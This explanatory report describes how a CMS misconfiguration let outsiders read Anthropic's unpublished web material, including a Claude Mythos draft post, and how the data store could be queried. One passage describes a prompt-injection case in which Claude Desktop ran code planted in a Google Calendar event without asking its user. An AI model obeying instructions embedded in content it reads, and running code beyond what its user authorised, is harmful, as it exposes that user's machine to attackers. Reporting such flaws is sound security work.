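# How a content-management misconfiguration exposed Anthropic's Claude Mythos drafts in March 2026

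## What happened, and how a company website stores its content

In March 2026, anyone who knew how to request them could read close to 3,000 items that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, had stored in its website's content management system (CMS) but had not published on the site. A CMS is the software in which staff write, store and publish a website's pages and files. One of the items was a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet told the public about. The business magazine Fortune broke the story on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, took the count from Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge whom Fortune had asked to assess the material. A second Fortune article, Nolan (2026), *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing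 ‘step change’ in capabilities*, covered the model itself and named another reviewer, Roy Paz of LayerX Security. Anthropic shut off access after hearing from Fortune and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". The company added that the material consisted of early drafts and involved no customer data, and that its own AI tools had not caused the mistake.

### Anthropic and its models in March 2026

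Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company. It earns its money by selling access to Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce software. Two weeks after the exposure, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's value at around $380 billion and noted reports that it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

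At that time Anthropic sold its models in three sizes. Haiku was the smallest, fastest and cheapest, Sonnet came next, and Opus was the largest and most capable. The strongest model on sale was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had introduced in February as an upgrade to its "smartest model". It cost $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The draft post placed Mythos in a new tier above Opus. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April announcement of a first version, called Claude Mythos Preview, supports that ranking. It describes Opus 4.6 as the company's "next-best model" and lists prices five times as high for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since replaced all of these models with newer ones.

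### One blog post, from the editor's screen to the reader

A traditional CMS such as WordPress stores a website's text and page designs and combines them for each visitor. A headless CMS only stores the content and delivers it on request, so the customer builds separate software to turn it into pages. According to Melvær's *Headless CMS Explained*, a guide from the CMS maker Sanity, the stored content is the "body" and the software that presents it is the "head", which the product lacks. Companies accept the extra work because the same text can then feed a website, a phone app and a shop-window display without anyone copying it across.

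In its statement to Fortune, Anthropic referred to "one of our external CMS tools" without naming the product. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an outside technical analysis published about a week later on the personal website iter.ca, identifies it as Sanity, mainly from the format of the image addresses on Anthropic's site. Anthropic does not confirm this in either Fortune article, but the identification looks reliable because anyone can inspect those addresses. Sanity's documentation can therefore be used to explain the missing steps.

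To announce a product, an employee might open the CMS's editing screen and fill in separate fields for the headline, text and date. The CMS saves these as a *document*, a structured record that is not yet a finished page. Fortune saw the Mythos announcement in this form. Nolan described it as structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date. If the employee adds a picture or a PDF, the CMS stores that file separately and the document points to it. Sanity uses the word *asset* only for these uploaded files, but Fortune's count of close to 3,000 "assets" covers any item in the collection.

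Documents and files are stored in one central collection, the *data store*, which Fortune also called a cache, a trove and a data lake. Within it, Sanity's customers group their documents into *datasets*, and each dataset has one setting, public or private, that controls who may read its documents.

While the employee is still typing, her document is a draft. Sanity's *Drafts and versions* explains that a draft's ID starts with the prefix "drafts." and a published document's ID has no prefix. When she presses the publish button, the CMS copies the draft's content into a document without the prefix, which is all that "published in the CMS" means. If she keeps editing, the CMS saves her changes in a new draft, and the published copy stays the same until she publishes again.

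Visitors to the website see a document only after a second machine, the company's web server, puts it on a page. When a reader's browser requests a page, the server fetches the published document from the data store, inserts the headline and text into a template, and sends back the finished page. Anthropic's site works roughly like this, according to iter.ca, although the analysis qualifies the middle step with "presumably". An outsider can observe that pages arrive ready-made and that the reader's browser never queries the CMS for their text, but has to infer what the server does before it sends a page, though the inference is fairly safe.

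### Published, but nowhere on the website

On a small WordPress blog, clicking "publish" normally puts a page online at once, so "published" can mean both that someone clicked the button and that the page is online. With a headless CMS, the button changes a document's status in the data store, but code on the web server determines whether the document has a page. If no code fetches the document, readers won't find it by browsing the site.

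In the data store, meanwhile, the document counts as finished. Sanity defines a published document as one that is "live on the public APIs and visible to unauthenticated requests", so if the dataset is public, anyone's program can read the document without logging in. The CMS does not serve drafts to unauthenticated requests.

If iter.ca is right, the Mythos announcement was in this in-between state, published in the CMS but with no instructions for the web server to build a page from it. Anthropic and Fortune called the text a draft in the everyday sense, meaning that the company had not released it, but it would not have been a draft in the CMS's technical sense. Sanity's rules give some support to iter.ca's inference, because Sanity should not have returned a document that still had the draft prefix to a member of the public.

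### Files that no page links to

Uploaded files raise a related but simpler problem. A file can be fully public even if no page mentions it. Links and search engines help people find a file's address, but anyone can type the address in, and the server doesn't ordinarily check how they got it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an ordinary post on the company's site, has one address for the page and another for the illustration at the top. The illustration's address has a different host name and ends in a string of forty letters and digits followed by the image's dimensions, 2000 by 1125 pixels. Nothing in that address depends on the page, and a browser can open the illustration on its own.

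Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, exposed a market-sensitive forecast this way on 26 November 2025, the day of the government's budget. *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), an investigation by the country's National Cyber Security Centre, reconstructs the morning from server logs. Shortly after 11:30, a web developer began uploading documents, including the forecast, to a "draft area" of the forecaster's WordPress site. Everyone involved wrongly believed that outsiders could not reach this area. The file's name differed from that of the March edition only in the month, so its address was easy to predict. Since the previous afternoon, the server had received 534 requests for the file, all of which failed because it had not yet been uploaded. Of these, 520 carried the same unusual browser signature and very probably came from an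 automated script. One of the machines behind those requests completed the first download at 11:35:17. By 11:41, the news agency Reuters was reporting figures from the forecast. The investigators counted at least 24,701 downloads.

Guessing of that kind would not have worked against Sanity. Its file addresses contain a *hash*, a string that the system computes from the file's contents, and Sanity's *Keeping your data safe* describes these addresses as impractical to guess. (The forty characters in the address of Anthropic's illustration fit that description.) But anyone who has the address can fetch the file, even if the file is stored in a private dataset. The files' security therefore depends on whether a stranger can get the addresses in bulk, and the obvious place to get them is the data store.

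### Asking the data store directly

The web server and the data store communicate through an *API*, an interface through which one program requests data from another. A request can cover many items at once. An example in Sanity's documentation takes only a few lines to retrieve the titles and dates of the ten newest posts, and the reply is a bare list with no page design. A program that queries the API can retrieve whatever the data store will return, which may be much more than the website's designers chose to link.

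The API has its own internet address, so programs other than the web server can also send it requests. In Anthropic's case, Nolan reported, anyone with technical knowledge could request information about the system's files, and it would return unpublished ones along with the rest.

The usual way to prevent this is *authentication*, which means checking who is making a request. People authenticate by logging in, and programs do it by sending a secret string called an *access token* with the request. A private dataset requires authentication for every request, but anyone can read a public one without a login, password or token, which is called *unauthenticated access*.

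A public dataset can be a reasonable choice. On some websites, the reader's browser fetches text directly from the CMS. A secret token can't protect the dataset there, because the site would have to include the token in the page's code, where any visitor could find it. Sanity warns customers against exposing tokens this way for that reason. If the dataset contains only text that is already on the website, open access reveals nothing new. The risk arises when the same dataset also holds finished documents that the company wants to keep private for now.

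According to Nolan, files uploaded to Anthropic's CMS were *public by default*, meaning that anyone could read them unless a member of staff explicitly marked them as private. iter.ca describes a similar default for published documents. With this kind of default, an employee who forgets to mark a file as private gets no error message, and the website looks normal. When files are private by default, forgetting to make one public tends to be noticed quickly, because a picture is missing or a page is empty and someone complains.

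### Timeline

- **13 March 2026:** creation and last edit of the draft post, according to the iter.ca reconstruction.
- **26 March 2026:** Fortune alerts Anthropic and, that evening, publishes both articles.
- **27 March 2026:** the author of the iter.ca reconstruction finds the remaining access closed.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview.

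## The settings that made unpublished material readable

Anthropic, the security experts who spoke to Fortune, and the iter.ca reconstruction each gave a different account of why outsiders could read the data store. All three agree that the CMS returned unpublished material to people who shouldn't have had it. They differ on whether the mistake was one setting for the whole collection, many separate choices about individual files, or something Anthropic has not described.

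### Three accounts of the cause

Anthropic gave the shortest account. It described the CMS tool as "external", which suggests a supplier's product, and cited "human error in the CMS configuration", which suggests a mistake by whoever set the product up, presumably Anthropic's own staff. The statement does not specify which setting was wrong, who chose it or how long it had been that way.

A company spokesperson denied that Claude, Cowork (Anthropic's AI agent for office tasks) or "any Anthropic AI tools" were involved. Nolan explained that the question came up because several technology companies had recently suffered faults caused by AI-written code or AI agents, and Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its own software development with Claude. Nobody outside the company can check the denial. Anthropic's job advertisement *Design Engineer, Web* includes "Claude-powered" page generators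 and content workflows among the tools the new engineer would build, so AI may well be used close to the CMS. But the advertisement is no evidence that such a tool touched the Mythos post, and a person leaving a setting unchanged would be enough to explain the exposure.

Fortune's experts blamed the CMS's default setting, which made uploads public, and thought Anthropic had forgotten to restrict some of the files. In her second article, Nolan described an error "on the part of users" of the CMS. She called the CMS "off-the-shelf" but did not name it.

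Other outlets repeated this version. The Decoder, a news site about AI, blamed a default setting that made uploaded files public. *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic’s Secrets*, from the data-protection group DPEX Network, added that staff had not changed the default. Neither offers evidence beyond Fortune's. The Decoder also called the nearly 3,000 assets Fortune counted "internal documents", though many were leftover banners and logos.

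The iter.ca post attributes the exposure to the access setting for the whole collection. It says Anthropic had left on Sanity's default of unauthenticated access, which Anthropic's site did not need. The author had Claude send requests to the API, and Claude retrieved the content behind Anthropic's web pages, which is direct evidence that unauthenticated access was on. The author had to infer how the draft post came to be among the readable documents.

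### Whether the CMS was Sanity

The details of datasets and document names matter only if Anthropic's CMS was Sanity. Besides the image addresses on Anthropic's site, iter.ca cites a request in GROQ, Sanity's own query language, in the source code of an archived copy of the draft post. The request is the more useful clue because it ties the draft post itself to Sanity, and Anthropic may have several CMS tools, since it referred to "one of our external CMS tools".

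A Sanity marketing page for software companies lists Anthropic among the firms that run their websites on its product, which supports the identification. Anthropic's job advertisement mentions only "our headless CMS architecture", which would fit Sanity or any of its competitors. Together, the evidence leaves little doubt that Anthropic used Sanity, but it provides much less information about how Anthropic had set it up.

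### Public and private datasets

A single Sanity dataset can hold blog posts, staff profiles and product pages, and its public or private setting applies to all of them. An administrator can change that setting with one command or in the project's management console.

Many customers probably get a public dataset without giving it much thought. Sanity's *Init CLI command reference* describes a ready-made option that creates a public dataset named "production" for a new project. Customers who want a private dataset have to specify it, and those on the free plan can't, because Sanity offers them only public ones. According to Sanity's *Datasets*, private datasets are a paid feature, and those on a trial account revert to public if the trial ends without an upgrade.

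No public evidence shows how Anthropic's dataset became publicly readable, or whether it was by any of these routes. But Anthropic's subscription can't have prevented it from restricting access in March 2026, because it turned off unauthenticated access overnight after iter.ca wrote to the company.

Anthropic's website may have relied on the public setting, even if it didn't need to. Outsiders can see that readers' browsers never contact the CMS, but they can't see whether the web server sends an access token when it reads the dataset. If it sent none, the website was relying on the public setting, and an administrator who made the dataset private without first giving the server a token would have broken the site's pages. This reliance would have been only a convenience, because a server can keep a token secret.

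Sanity advises developers to send requests without a token when the reply must contain only published content, because such requests can never return a draft. If a server's token can read drafts, a programming mistake might put an unfinished text on the live site. An engineer could therefore have kept the dataset public as a precaution, assuming that everything in it marked as published was fit for the public to read.

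### Why a true draft would have stayed hidden

This protection for drafts makes the exposure puzzling at first, since it should have hidden an unreleased announcement even in a public dataset.

Sanity protects drafts through their document IDs. It treats each ID as a path, like a file path with dots instead of slashes. The prefix "drafts." puts a document in something like a drafts folder, and the prefix "versions." is for changes that a customer has bundled for a coordinated release. A document whose ID has no dot sits at the top level, which Sanity calls the root.

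Sanity's *IDs and Paths* gives the resulting rule that any document whose ID contains a dot is private. Only a logged-in user, or a program with a token that allows reading, can see it. In a public dataset, anyone can read "post-123", but people without that access can't read "drafts.post-123". Customers can't make dotted documents public, but Sanity suggests using IDs such as "contacts.abc123" for records that should stay private within a public dataset.

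An unauthenticated request for a draft by its exact ID doesn't return the text. According to Sanity's *Doc API reference*, the reply only repeats the ID and gives "permission" as the reason for omitting the document. This protection was in place well before the exposure. In a help thread, Sanity (2023) told a customer that nobody can see drafts in a public dataset without authentication.

If a dataset is public, anyone can read a document in it whose ID has no dot, whatever the document contains. This is true even if the text is unfinished, its publication date is in the future, or the website has no page for it.

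The draft Mythos post was almost certainly a published document in the CMS's terms. The request in the archived copy includes the post's ID, which is a single word without a dot, and iter.ca later retrieved the text under the same ID from the revision history. Somebody with a token could have read a true draft, but Fortune described a system that required no login.

### How the post could be published without a page

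The ID is strong evidence for iter.ca's inference that Anthropic had published the post in the CMS. Its inference that the code for the post's web page was still missing is more of a guess, since outsiders can't see the code on Anthropic's server. The code might already have existed but been set to hide the post until the publication date in the document. Either way, visitors to the website wouldn't have found the post.

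It is less clear how the document came to be published. Someone may have pressed the publish button, but a document can also be published without that step. In reply to a customer's question, Sanity explained that a document counts as published from the start if a program creates it without the "drafts." prefix in its ID. This happens when a developer's script creates a new document without specifying an ID.

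The post's ID is weak evidence for this second route. Sanity's editing tool, Studio, gives each new document a long random ID that the editor can't change. The Mythos document had a short, readable ID, so a developer probably supplied it. If the developer did so in a script, the document may have been published as soon as it was created. But developers can also build a fixed ID into Studio for a one-off page, such as a home page, which an editor would then write and publish in the usual way. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

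The kind of human error depends on whether someone pressed the button or ran a script. The button showed the word "Publish", but a person running a script may never have known that the document had a published status.

Neither person would have had to be careless by the standards of a headless CMS. A developer building an announcement page needs some text to test it with, so a team could come to think of publishing in the CMS as a harmless internal step. It would have been harmless if the dataset had been private.

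### Uploaded files have no draft stage

The public setting alone is enough to expose pictures, PDFs and other files. Sanity's *Assets* explains that every uploaded file also has its own document describing it. Sanity's sample documents include the file's original name, size, upload time and web address. The document's ID is the word "image" or "file", the hash of the contents and the file type, joined by hyphens. Because the ID has no dot, anyone can read the document in a public dataset.

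Sanity's *Upload, query, and delete assets* gives an example in which a developer uploads a photograph of a bicycle and adds it to a draft post. The draft's ID starts with "drafts.", and the ID of the photograph's record starts with "image-". If the dataset is public, strangers can't read the post until the developer publishes it, but they can find and open the photograph immediately. The guide also includes a short request that lists twenty images with their names and addresses, and a program can request more.

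The cards therefore reveal addresses that nobody could have guessed. Making the dataset private hides the cards, but anyone who has already noted an address can still use it.

Sanity sells enterprise customers a separate file store, the Media Library, where they can make individual files private. It holds files for a whole organisation, and staff can link them to particular websites. According to Sanity's *Asset visibility*, uploads to the Media Library are public unless the uploader switches them to private. Private files are available only to logged-in users and people who have a *signed URL*, a digitally signed link that expires after a set time. If staff later make a public file private, Sanity's delivery servers can keep handing out stored copies for up to 30 days.

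Suppose a company is preparing to launch a product next month and keeps its website content in Sanity. It has an announcement that staff are still writing, a Q&A that they have published in the CMS without building a web page for it, a PDF price list uploaded to the dataset, and a product photograph in the Media Library. The table shows who can read each one.

| Item | Dot in its ID? | If the dataset is public | If the dataset is private |
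|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, still a true draft | Yes | Logged-in users and programs with a suitable token | The same people and programs |
| Questions and answers, published in the CMS without a page | No | Anyone | Logged-in users and programs with a suitable token |
| Price list, a PDF stored with the dataset | No | Anyone, and the dataset supplies the address | Anyone who already has the address, though strangers can't look it up |
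| Photograph in the Media Library, marked public | The file's own setting decides | Anyone with its address | Anyone with its address |
| The same photograph, marked private | The file's own setting decides | Logged-in users and people with a signed URL | The same people |

The Mythos post was like the questions and answers, and a private dataset would have protected it completely. The PDF about the chief executives' retreat was probably like the price list.

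### Whether staff could have set the files as private

Fortune's experts said that uploads were public "unless explicitly set as private". But Sanity offers that per-file setting only in its Media Library. If the files were stored in a Sanity dataset, an employee who uploaded the retreat PDF could not have forgotten to make it private, because there was no option to do so.

The dates make it unlikely that Anthropic kept most of the material in the Media Library, although the experts' description fits it very well. Sanity's *Improved responsive panel behaviour, sidebar popovers, and support for private assets* (2026), released on 7 January, let editors select private Media Library files in Studio. Older versions of Studio still accepted only public files. Signed URLs followed a week later, in Sanity's *PDF previews, signed URLs, static video renditions, and draft indicators* (2026), about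 ten weeks before the exposure. Much of what the experts looked at appeared to be left over from past blog posts, and staff had presumably uploaded a good deal of it before 2026.

The address of an Anthropic image that appears in iter.ca is also evidence against the use of the Media Library. It has the same form as Sanity's example addresses for files stored with a dataset, while the example addresses for the Media Library begin differently. But this is only one image, and a company can use both stores, so the other files could still have been in the Media Library.

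Perhaps the experts were describing the dataset's setting, and the article reported it less precisely. If so, it is wrong to say that Anthropic forgot to restrict "some documents", because that setting applies to the whole dataset. The experts may also have been describing how such products usually work. Nolan wrote that files "typically" receive a public address, which sounds more like general knowledge than a report on one company's settings. Looking at the data store from outside, the experts could see that a file opened without a login, but they couldn't see what choices the employee had when uploading it.

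Anthropic could clear this up by saying whether it used the Media Library and whether staff had marked any files there as private. If some files in the data store could not be opened while others could, that would suggest staff had set access for each file individually, but neither Fortune nor iter.ca reported such a mix.

### How far "human error" and "unsafe default" compete

"Human error", which blames Anthropic, and "unsafe default", which blames its supplier, are mostly compatible explanations. DPEX Network was right to combine them, because the exposure required both. If Sanity's datasets had been private by default, the same actions by Anthropic's staff would not have let strangers read the post. An Anthropic administrator could also have prevented the exposure by switching the dataset to private.

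The accounts conflict over what the error was. In Fortune's account, staff failed to mark individual uploads as private. With close to 3,000 items exposed, that would mean a huge number of separate lapses, and a privacy setting that people miss that often is badly designed. In iter.ca's account, a single setting exposed everything. Somebody may have left it unchanged years earlier, when the dataset held only ordinary blog posts that needed no protection. The second account requires far fewer mistakes and fits Anthropic's wording better, since "configuration" suggests the way someone set up the system more than a slip in using it.

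Sanity has good arguments against calling its default unsafe. It states openly that everyone can read a public dataset, and many websites need one. The default also has a safeguard, the dot rule, which keeps unfinished work private without any effort from the customer. A company that keeps unreleased texts as drafts and uploads nothing confidential can safely leave its dataset public.

The safeguard depends on staff knowing things that their screens may not show. An editor who presses "Publish" and sees no new page on the website can reasonably assume that nothing has become public. An employee who attaches a PDF to a draft would naturally expect the PDF to be as private as the draft. Both are wrong if the dataset is public. This default is unsafe for a company that prepares secret product launches in the same dataset as its public pages, even if it suits a small blog.

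Anthropic still bears most of the responsibility. The private setting was available, Sanity had documented what the public one did, and a company with its own security staff can be expected to check who can read a system that holds its announcements. But "human error" suggests a single blunder by one person, which may not be what happened. One person could reasonably have left the dataset public, believing it would hold only material fit for release, and another could reasonably have published the Mythos post, believing it would stay out of sight until it had a page. Neither decision would have exposed the post without the other.

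## How the material was found

Neither of Fortune's 26 March articles clearly identifies who first noticed that outsiders could read Anthropic's data store. Nolan named two researchers who had examined the documents, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, but her two descriptions of their part in the discovery don't quite match, and other outlets based conflicting accounts on those descriptions.

### Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels

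Paz is a senior AI security researcher at LayerX Security, which sells protection for web browsers. About six weeks before the exposure, he had publicised a flaw in Claude Desktop's add-ons, which let Claude operate other programs on a user's computer. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* names Paz as the writer of LayerX's report, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* gives the date as 9 February.

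The attack began with an event in the victim's Google Calendar, titled "Task Management", that contained instructions to download and run some code. When the victim asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude treated the event's text as a task and ran the code without asking for confirmation. LayerX gave the flaw the highest severity score and reported that Anthropic had decided not to fix it for the time being. Paz therefore knew Anthropic's products well and had recently disagreed with the company. But a flaw in desktop add-ons has little to do with a website's CMS, so this work is not evidence that he was searching the website.

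Pauwels is a doctoral student. According to his University of Cambridge page, which also lists teaching in computer networking and cryptography, he works on ways for messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp to hide who is talking to whom, even from someone watching the network traffic. Anyone with that background could send requests to an API and understand the replies, though none of it is specific to content management systems.

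Nolan had already worked with Pauwels and with LayerX, Paz's employer, to check someone else's findings. Nolan (2025), in *Phia, a popular AI shopping agent founded by Bill Gates’ daughter*, reported that a shopping add-on for web browsers had been sending its maker copies of the pages its users visited, including bank statements and private emails. Maahir Sharma, a software engineer in Dublin, discovered this. LayerX then replicated his findings, and Pauwels also analysed the add-on. The article does not mention Paz.

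### Who found the data store

In her article about the Mythos model, Nolan attributed her description of the exposed material to documents that Paz and Pauwels had "separately located". She wrote in both articles that Fortune had asked Pauwels to assess the material. The business news site Quartz credited Nolan with the discovery, while OODA Loop's short technology brief, *Leak reveals Anthropic’s ‘Mythos,’ a powerful AI model*, credited outside researchers.

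| Source | Who found the material | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nolan, on the retreat and the data store | No name | Pauwels, "who Fortune asked to assess and review the material" |
| Nolan, on the model | Paz and Pauwels, who "separately located and reviewed" documents | Paz and Pauwels, with a request from Fortune mentioned only for Pauwels |
| Quartz | Nolan, who "identified the exposed data" | Paz and Pauwels, both "at Fortune's request" |
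| OODA Loop | "independent security researchers" | No name |
| iter.ca | Paz and Pauwels, as the people from whom Fortune "got the post" | No name |
| Pauwels's University of Cambridge page | No name | Pauwels, who lists both articles as news he was "asked to comment on" |

Fortune asked Pauwels to assess the material, so somebody at the magazine almost certainly knew of the data store before he did. His own page, the closest thing to a first-hand account from any of the three, supports this. He groups the two articles there with the one about the shopping add-on, in which he was plainly commenting on someone else's find.

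"Located" can still be accurate if Nolan told Pauwels that the data store was open, because Pauwels would have had to send his own requests to find the documents. "Separately" would then mean that he and Paz each retrieved the documents without relying on the other's copies.

Paz's role is much less certain. Only Quartz, and not Nolan herself, wrote that Fortune had asked him for anything. He may have found the data store himself and taken it to Fortune, or Nolan may have approached him as she had approached his colleagues about the shopping add-on. His next appearance in Fortune makes the second possibility slightly more likely. When Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code a few days later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quoted Paz at length as an outside expert. She recalled the Mythos exposure there but didn't mention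 that Paz had discovered it, though that would have been an obvious way to introduce him. She also traced the news of the source-code leak to a post on X, but gave no such origin for the Mythos material.

Quartz may be right that Nolan found the data store, but it doesn't explain how it knows, and the rest of its report retells Fortune's. "Identified" could mean that she was the first to report it. Fortune itself did not claim to have found the data store. *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026), the magazine's technology newsletter the next morning, carried an item signed by Nolan that said only that Fortune had "reviewed" descriptions of the model. By 31 March she was describing the post as "obtained by Fortune", a phrase that reporters use both for documents they fetched and for documents somebody gave them. The versions from OODA Loop and iter.ca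 add no independent evidence either, and both probably go back to the words "separately located".

The wordings show only that Paz and Pauwels both examined the documents, and that Pauwels did so because Fortune asked him. The first discoverer could be Paz, Nolan or someone Fortune has not named. An unnamed source might have wanted anonymity for fear of legal trouble over reading a company's unreleased plans, even if the system required no password.

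### From a picture on the website to the data store

Whoever found the material needed little information to do so. The address of every picture that Anthropic's website loads from Sanity contains two labels. One is a project ID, an eight-character string that identifies the Sanity customer's project the picture belongs to. The other is the name of the dataset, in this case "website". Anthropic delivers its pictures through a *proxy*, a server that carries Anthropic's own name and fetches the files from Sanity. According to iter.ca, the proxy passes on only requests for images from Anthropic's site. It keeps Sanity's name out of the address but leaves both labels in it.

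Sanity's API addresses follow a fixed pattern with a slot for each label. An outsider who recognises the format can copy the labels from a picture's address, fill in the slots and send a query. The proxy can't prevent this, because the query goes straight to Sanity. The iter.ca author reached the dataset this way on the evening of 26 March.

The outsider still has to notice that some of the content in the replies isn't on the website, for example by requesting a list of documents and comparing it with the site's pages. The Mythos post would have been easy to spot in such a list, because its ID was "featureMythos" and Anthropic had no public product with that name. Finding the sensitive files would have taken longer, since most of the unpublished assets were leftover pictures from old posts.

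Nolan called the data store "publicly searchable". Her description of the system suggests she meant that anyone could send it a query and get an answer, not that its contents had turned up in Google.

A second method requires no searching. An ordinary query gets one reply, but Sanity also offers a *stream*, a connection that stays open and delivers each change to the content as it happens. Anyone hoping for early news of Anthropic's models could have left a program connected and waited for an unfamiliar name to appear.

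The iter.ca author suspects that someone was monitoring the API, "possibly" through the stream, and saw the post arrive. The author marks this as conjecture with a question mark. The stream's existence shows that such monitoring was feasible, but the author cites no log, witness or message from a watcher.

Someone may also have found the material by less technical means. Nolan noted that several of the assets had public browser addresses, so someone who received a link to one file might have wondered what else was stored in the same place. An employee of Anthropic or its supplier could also have tipped off a journalist. No evidence points to either explanation, but both would fit Fortune's wording as well as the watcher does.

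### The thirteen days before the report

The Mythos post was last edited on 13 March, thirteen days before Fortune published its articles on 26 March. The iter.ca author noted the gap but didn't try to explain it.

The delay after 13 March counts slightly against the idea of a watcher. A program connected to the stream would have received the post that day, and many people would have wanted to share news of an unannounced Anthropic model at once. The watcher may have checked the program's output only occasionally, or spent some time looking for a journalist. Fortune may also have had the material for several days, since its articles give the date it contacted Anthropic but not the date it learned of the data store. A one-off search shortly before 26 March would explain the dates without any of these delays.

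The post may not have been readable for the whole thirteen days. Publishing a document in the CMS changes its stored record, so the post was probably in its published state by its last edit. But the dataset also had to be public, and nobody has disclosed when that happened. If an administrator opened it on 20 March, for example, strangers had less than a week to read the post. The older files could have been exposed for much longer than thirteen days. If the dataset was public from the beginning, as iter.ca's account implies, anyone could have found a picture left over from an old blog post for as long as it had been there.

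Someone else probably knew about the post before the public did. The archived copy that helped iter.ca identify Sanity came from someone using the name M1Astra, and it includes the raw query and the API's reply. Such a query works only while the document is in the data store. The post was gone by the time the iter.ca author looked for it that evening, presumably because Anthropic had deleted it after hearing from Fortune. Nolan wrote that the draft had been available "prior to Thursday evening", and her articles did not go online until about 10:25 that night, New York time.

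That person could have been Paz, Pauwels or Nolan, if one of them later passed the reply on. Someone else who found the data store independently seems more likely, because a reporter with an exclusive story has little reason to share the raw text. M1Astra may have run the query or only saved what another person retrieved.

The text spread quickly. In an update on 27 March, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that the draft had apparently surfaced online in two versions with different names for the model, and that the text matched what Fortune had published. From then on, someone could have a copy without having visited the data store.

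Server logs could settle much of this, as they did for the British budget leak. Sanity would have received the requests to Anthropic's data store, so either Sanity or Anthropic would hold any comparable logs. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many people read the draft.

Even then, the logs might not include names, because a request made without a login carries no username. They would typically show a network address, a time and some details of the program that sent the request. Anthropic could use these to separate its own web server's traffic from other traffic, and perhaps to recognise a program that had stayed connected for weeks. It would have more trouble telling a journalist from a competitor if both had used ordinary home connections.

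### Whether AI tools made the find easier

Nolan argued that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, probably make this kind of exposure a bigger problem. They can automate crawling through public files and connecting related ones, she wrote, and can write scripts that scan a whole dataset for patterns a person might miss. This lets people with less skill find material that used to take an expert to find.

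The argument is plausible for a system like Sanity. A person who doesn't know Sanity's query language can ask an AI tool to list every document in a dataset and point out the ones with no matching web page. The tool could also pick out the few confidential-looking files among thousands, which is tedious for a human. It could then do the same for hundreds of other companies' websites.

But much of this was already easy. Sanity's documentation contains queries that a beginner can copy, and a conventional script can compare two lists. Spotting patterns in file names, one of the abilities Nolan mentioned, would have helped little in guessing the addresses of Anthropic's files, because those addresses contain hashes. It would have helped with the British budget forecast, but a simple script seems to have been enough.

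The iter.ca author used Claude to query Anthropic's data store, but only after the leak was public. The author had already recognised Sanity from the archived copy, suspected the API and worked out where to send the requests, which left Claude the last and simplest part. This is good evidence that an AI tool can retrieve content from an open dataset once someone points it there, but weak evidence that it would have found the dataset by itself.

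Nolan made her argument about such tools in general and didn't claim that anyone had used one to find the Mythos post. Neither of her articles describes how Paz or Pauwels searched. AI may have saved the discoverer some time, but a developer who knew Sanity could probably have found the post in a few minutes without it.

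## What the data store contained

Pauwels counted close to 3,000 assets linked to Anthropic's blog that had not appeared on the company's news or research pages. According to Nolan, many looked like discarded or unused images, banners and logos for past blog posts. The collection also included PDFs and audio files. Only a few of the items Fortune described were sensitive, and the most important was the draft post about Claude Mythos.

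### What the count measures

Each file counts as one asset, however trivial. If a designer makes four banners for a blog post and the company uses one, the other three are unpublished assets. Three hundred posts with ten leftover files each would account for the whole total. Anthropic also stores public reports in this dataset, so a PDF isn't suspicious in itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how the company tested the model, links to one of these reports. The report's address contains the same project ID and dataset name as those of the website's pictures.

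Some of the 3,000 assets may already have been public. Fortune's figure covers assets missing from the news and research pages, but Anthropic's site has other pages, such as product pages. A picture that appeared only on a product page could have counted as unpublished, depending on how Pauwels made the comparison. Fortune did not publish his method or a breakdown by file type. The figure is also an estimate, since Nolan wrote that there "appeared to be" close to 3,000 assets.

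Some retellings dropped these qualifications. Noqta's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Mythos, Its Most Powerful AI Model Yet* (2026) has "nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic documents" in its summary but "nearly 3,000 unpublished assets" in the article below it. The Decoder also described the assets as internal documents. Most readers take an internal document to be something like a memo, a contract or a plan, and a leak of 3,000 of those would have been far worse than a leak of old banners and a few sensitive files. Quartz stayed closer to the original with "files tied to Anthropic's blog".

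The number of files is a poor measure of the harm. The Claude Code leak a few days later involved roughly 1,900 files, and Nolan considered it potentially more damaging because those files contained the working code of one of Anthropic's most popular products.

### The retreat and the parental-leave image

Nolan wrote that "several" documents seemed to be private or internal. Besides the draft post, she described two.

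One document was a PDF about a two-day, invitation-only retreat for the chief executives of large European companies. It was to be held at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside, now a hotel and spa, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, planned to attend. The PDF described an "intimate gathering" with "thoughtful conversation". Guests would hear from lawmakers and policymakers about how businesses were adopting AI, and would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Nolan saw the event as part of Anthropic's effort to sell its models to big corporate customers. Anthropic confirmed the retreat and said it was one of a series it had hosted over the past year.

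The PDF did not list the guests, which limited the damage. But it let strangers see in advance where Amodei and a group of prominent executives would be staying, which could put them at risk. Fortune described the hotel without naming it.

The other item was an image whose title mentioned an employee's "parental leave". Nolan did not name the employee or describe the picture. The title alone reveals something personal, and a stranger could perhaps have seen it in a list of the files.

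The full list of sensitive items may be longer. Nolan also mentioned "details of upcoming product announcements", in the plural, but the Mythos model is the only unreleased product she identified.

### What Anthropic said was not involved

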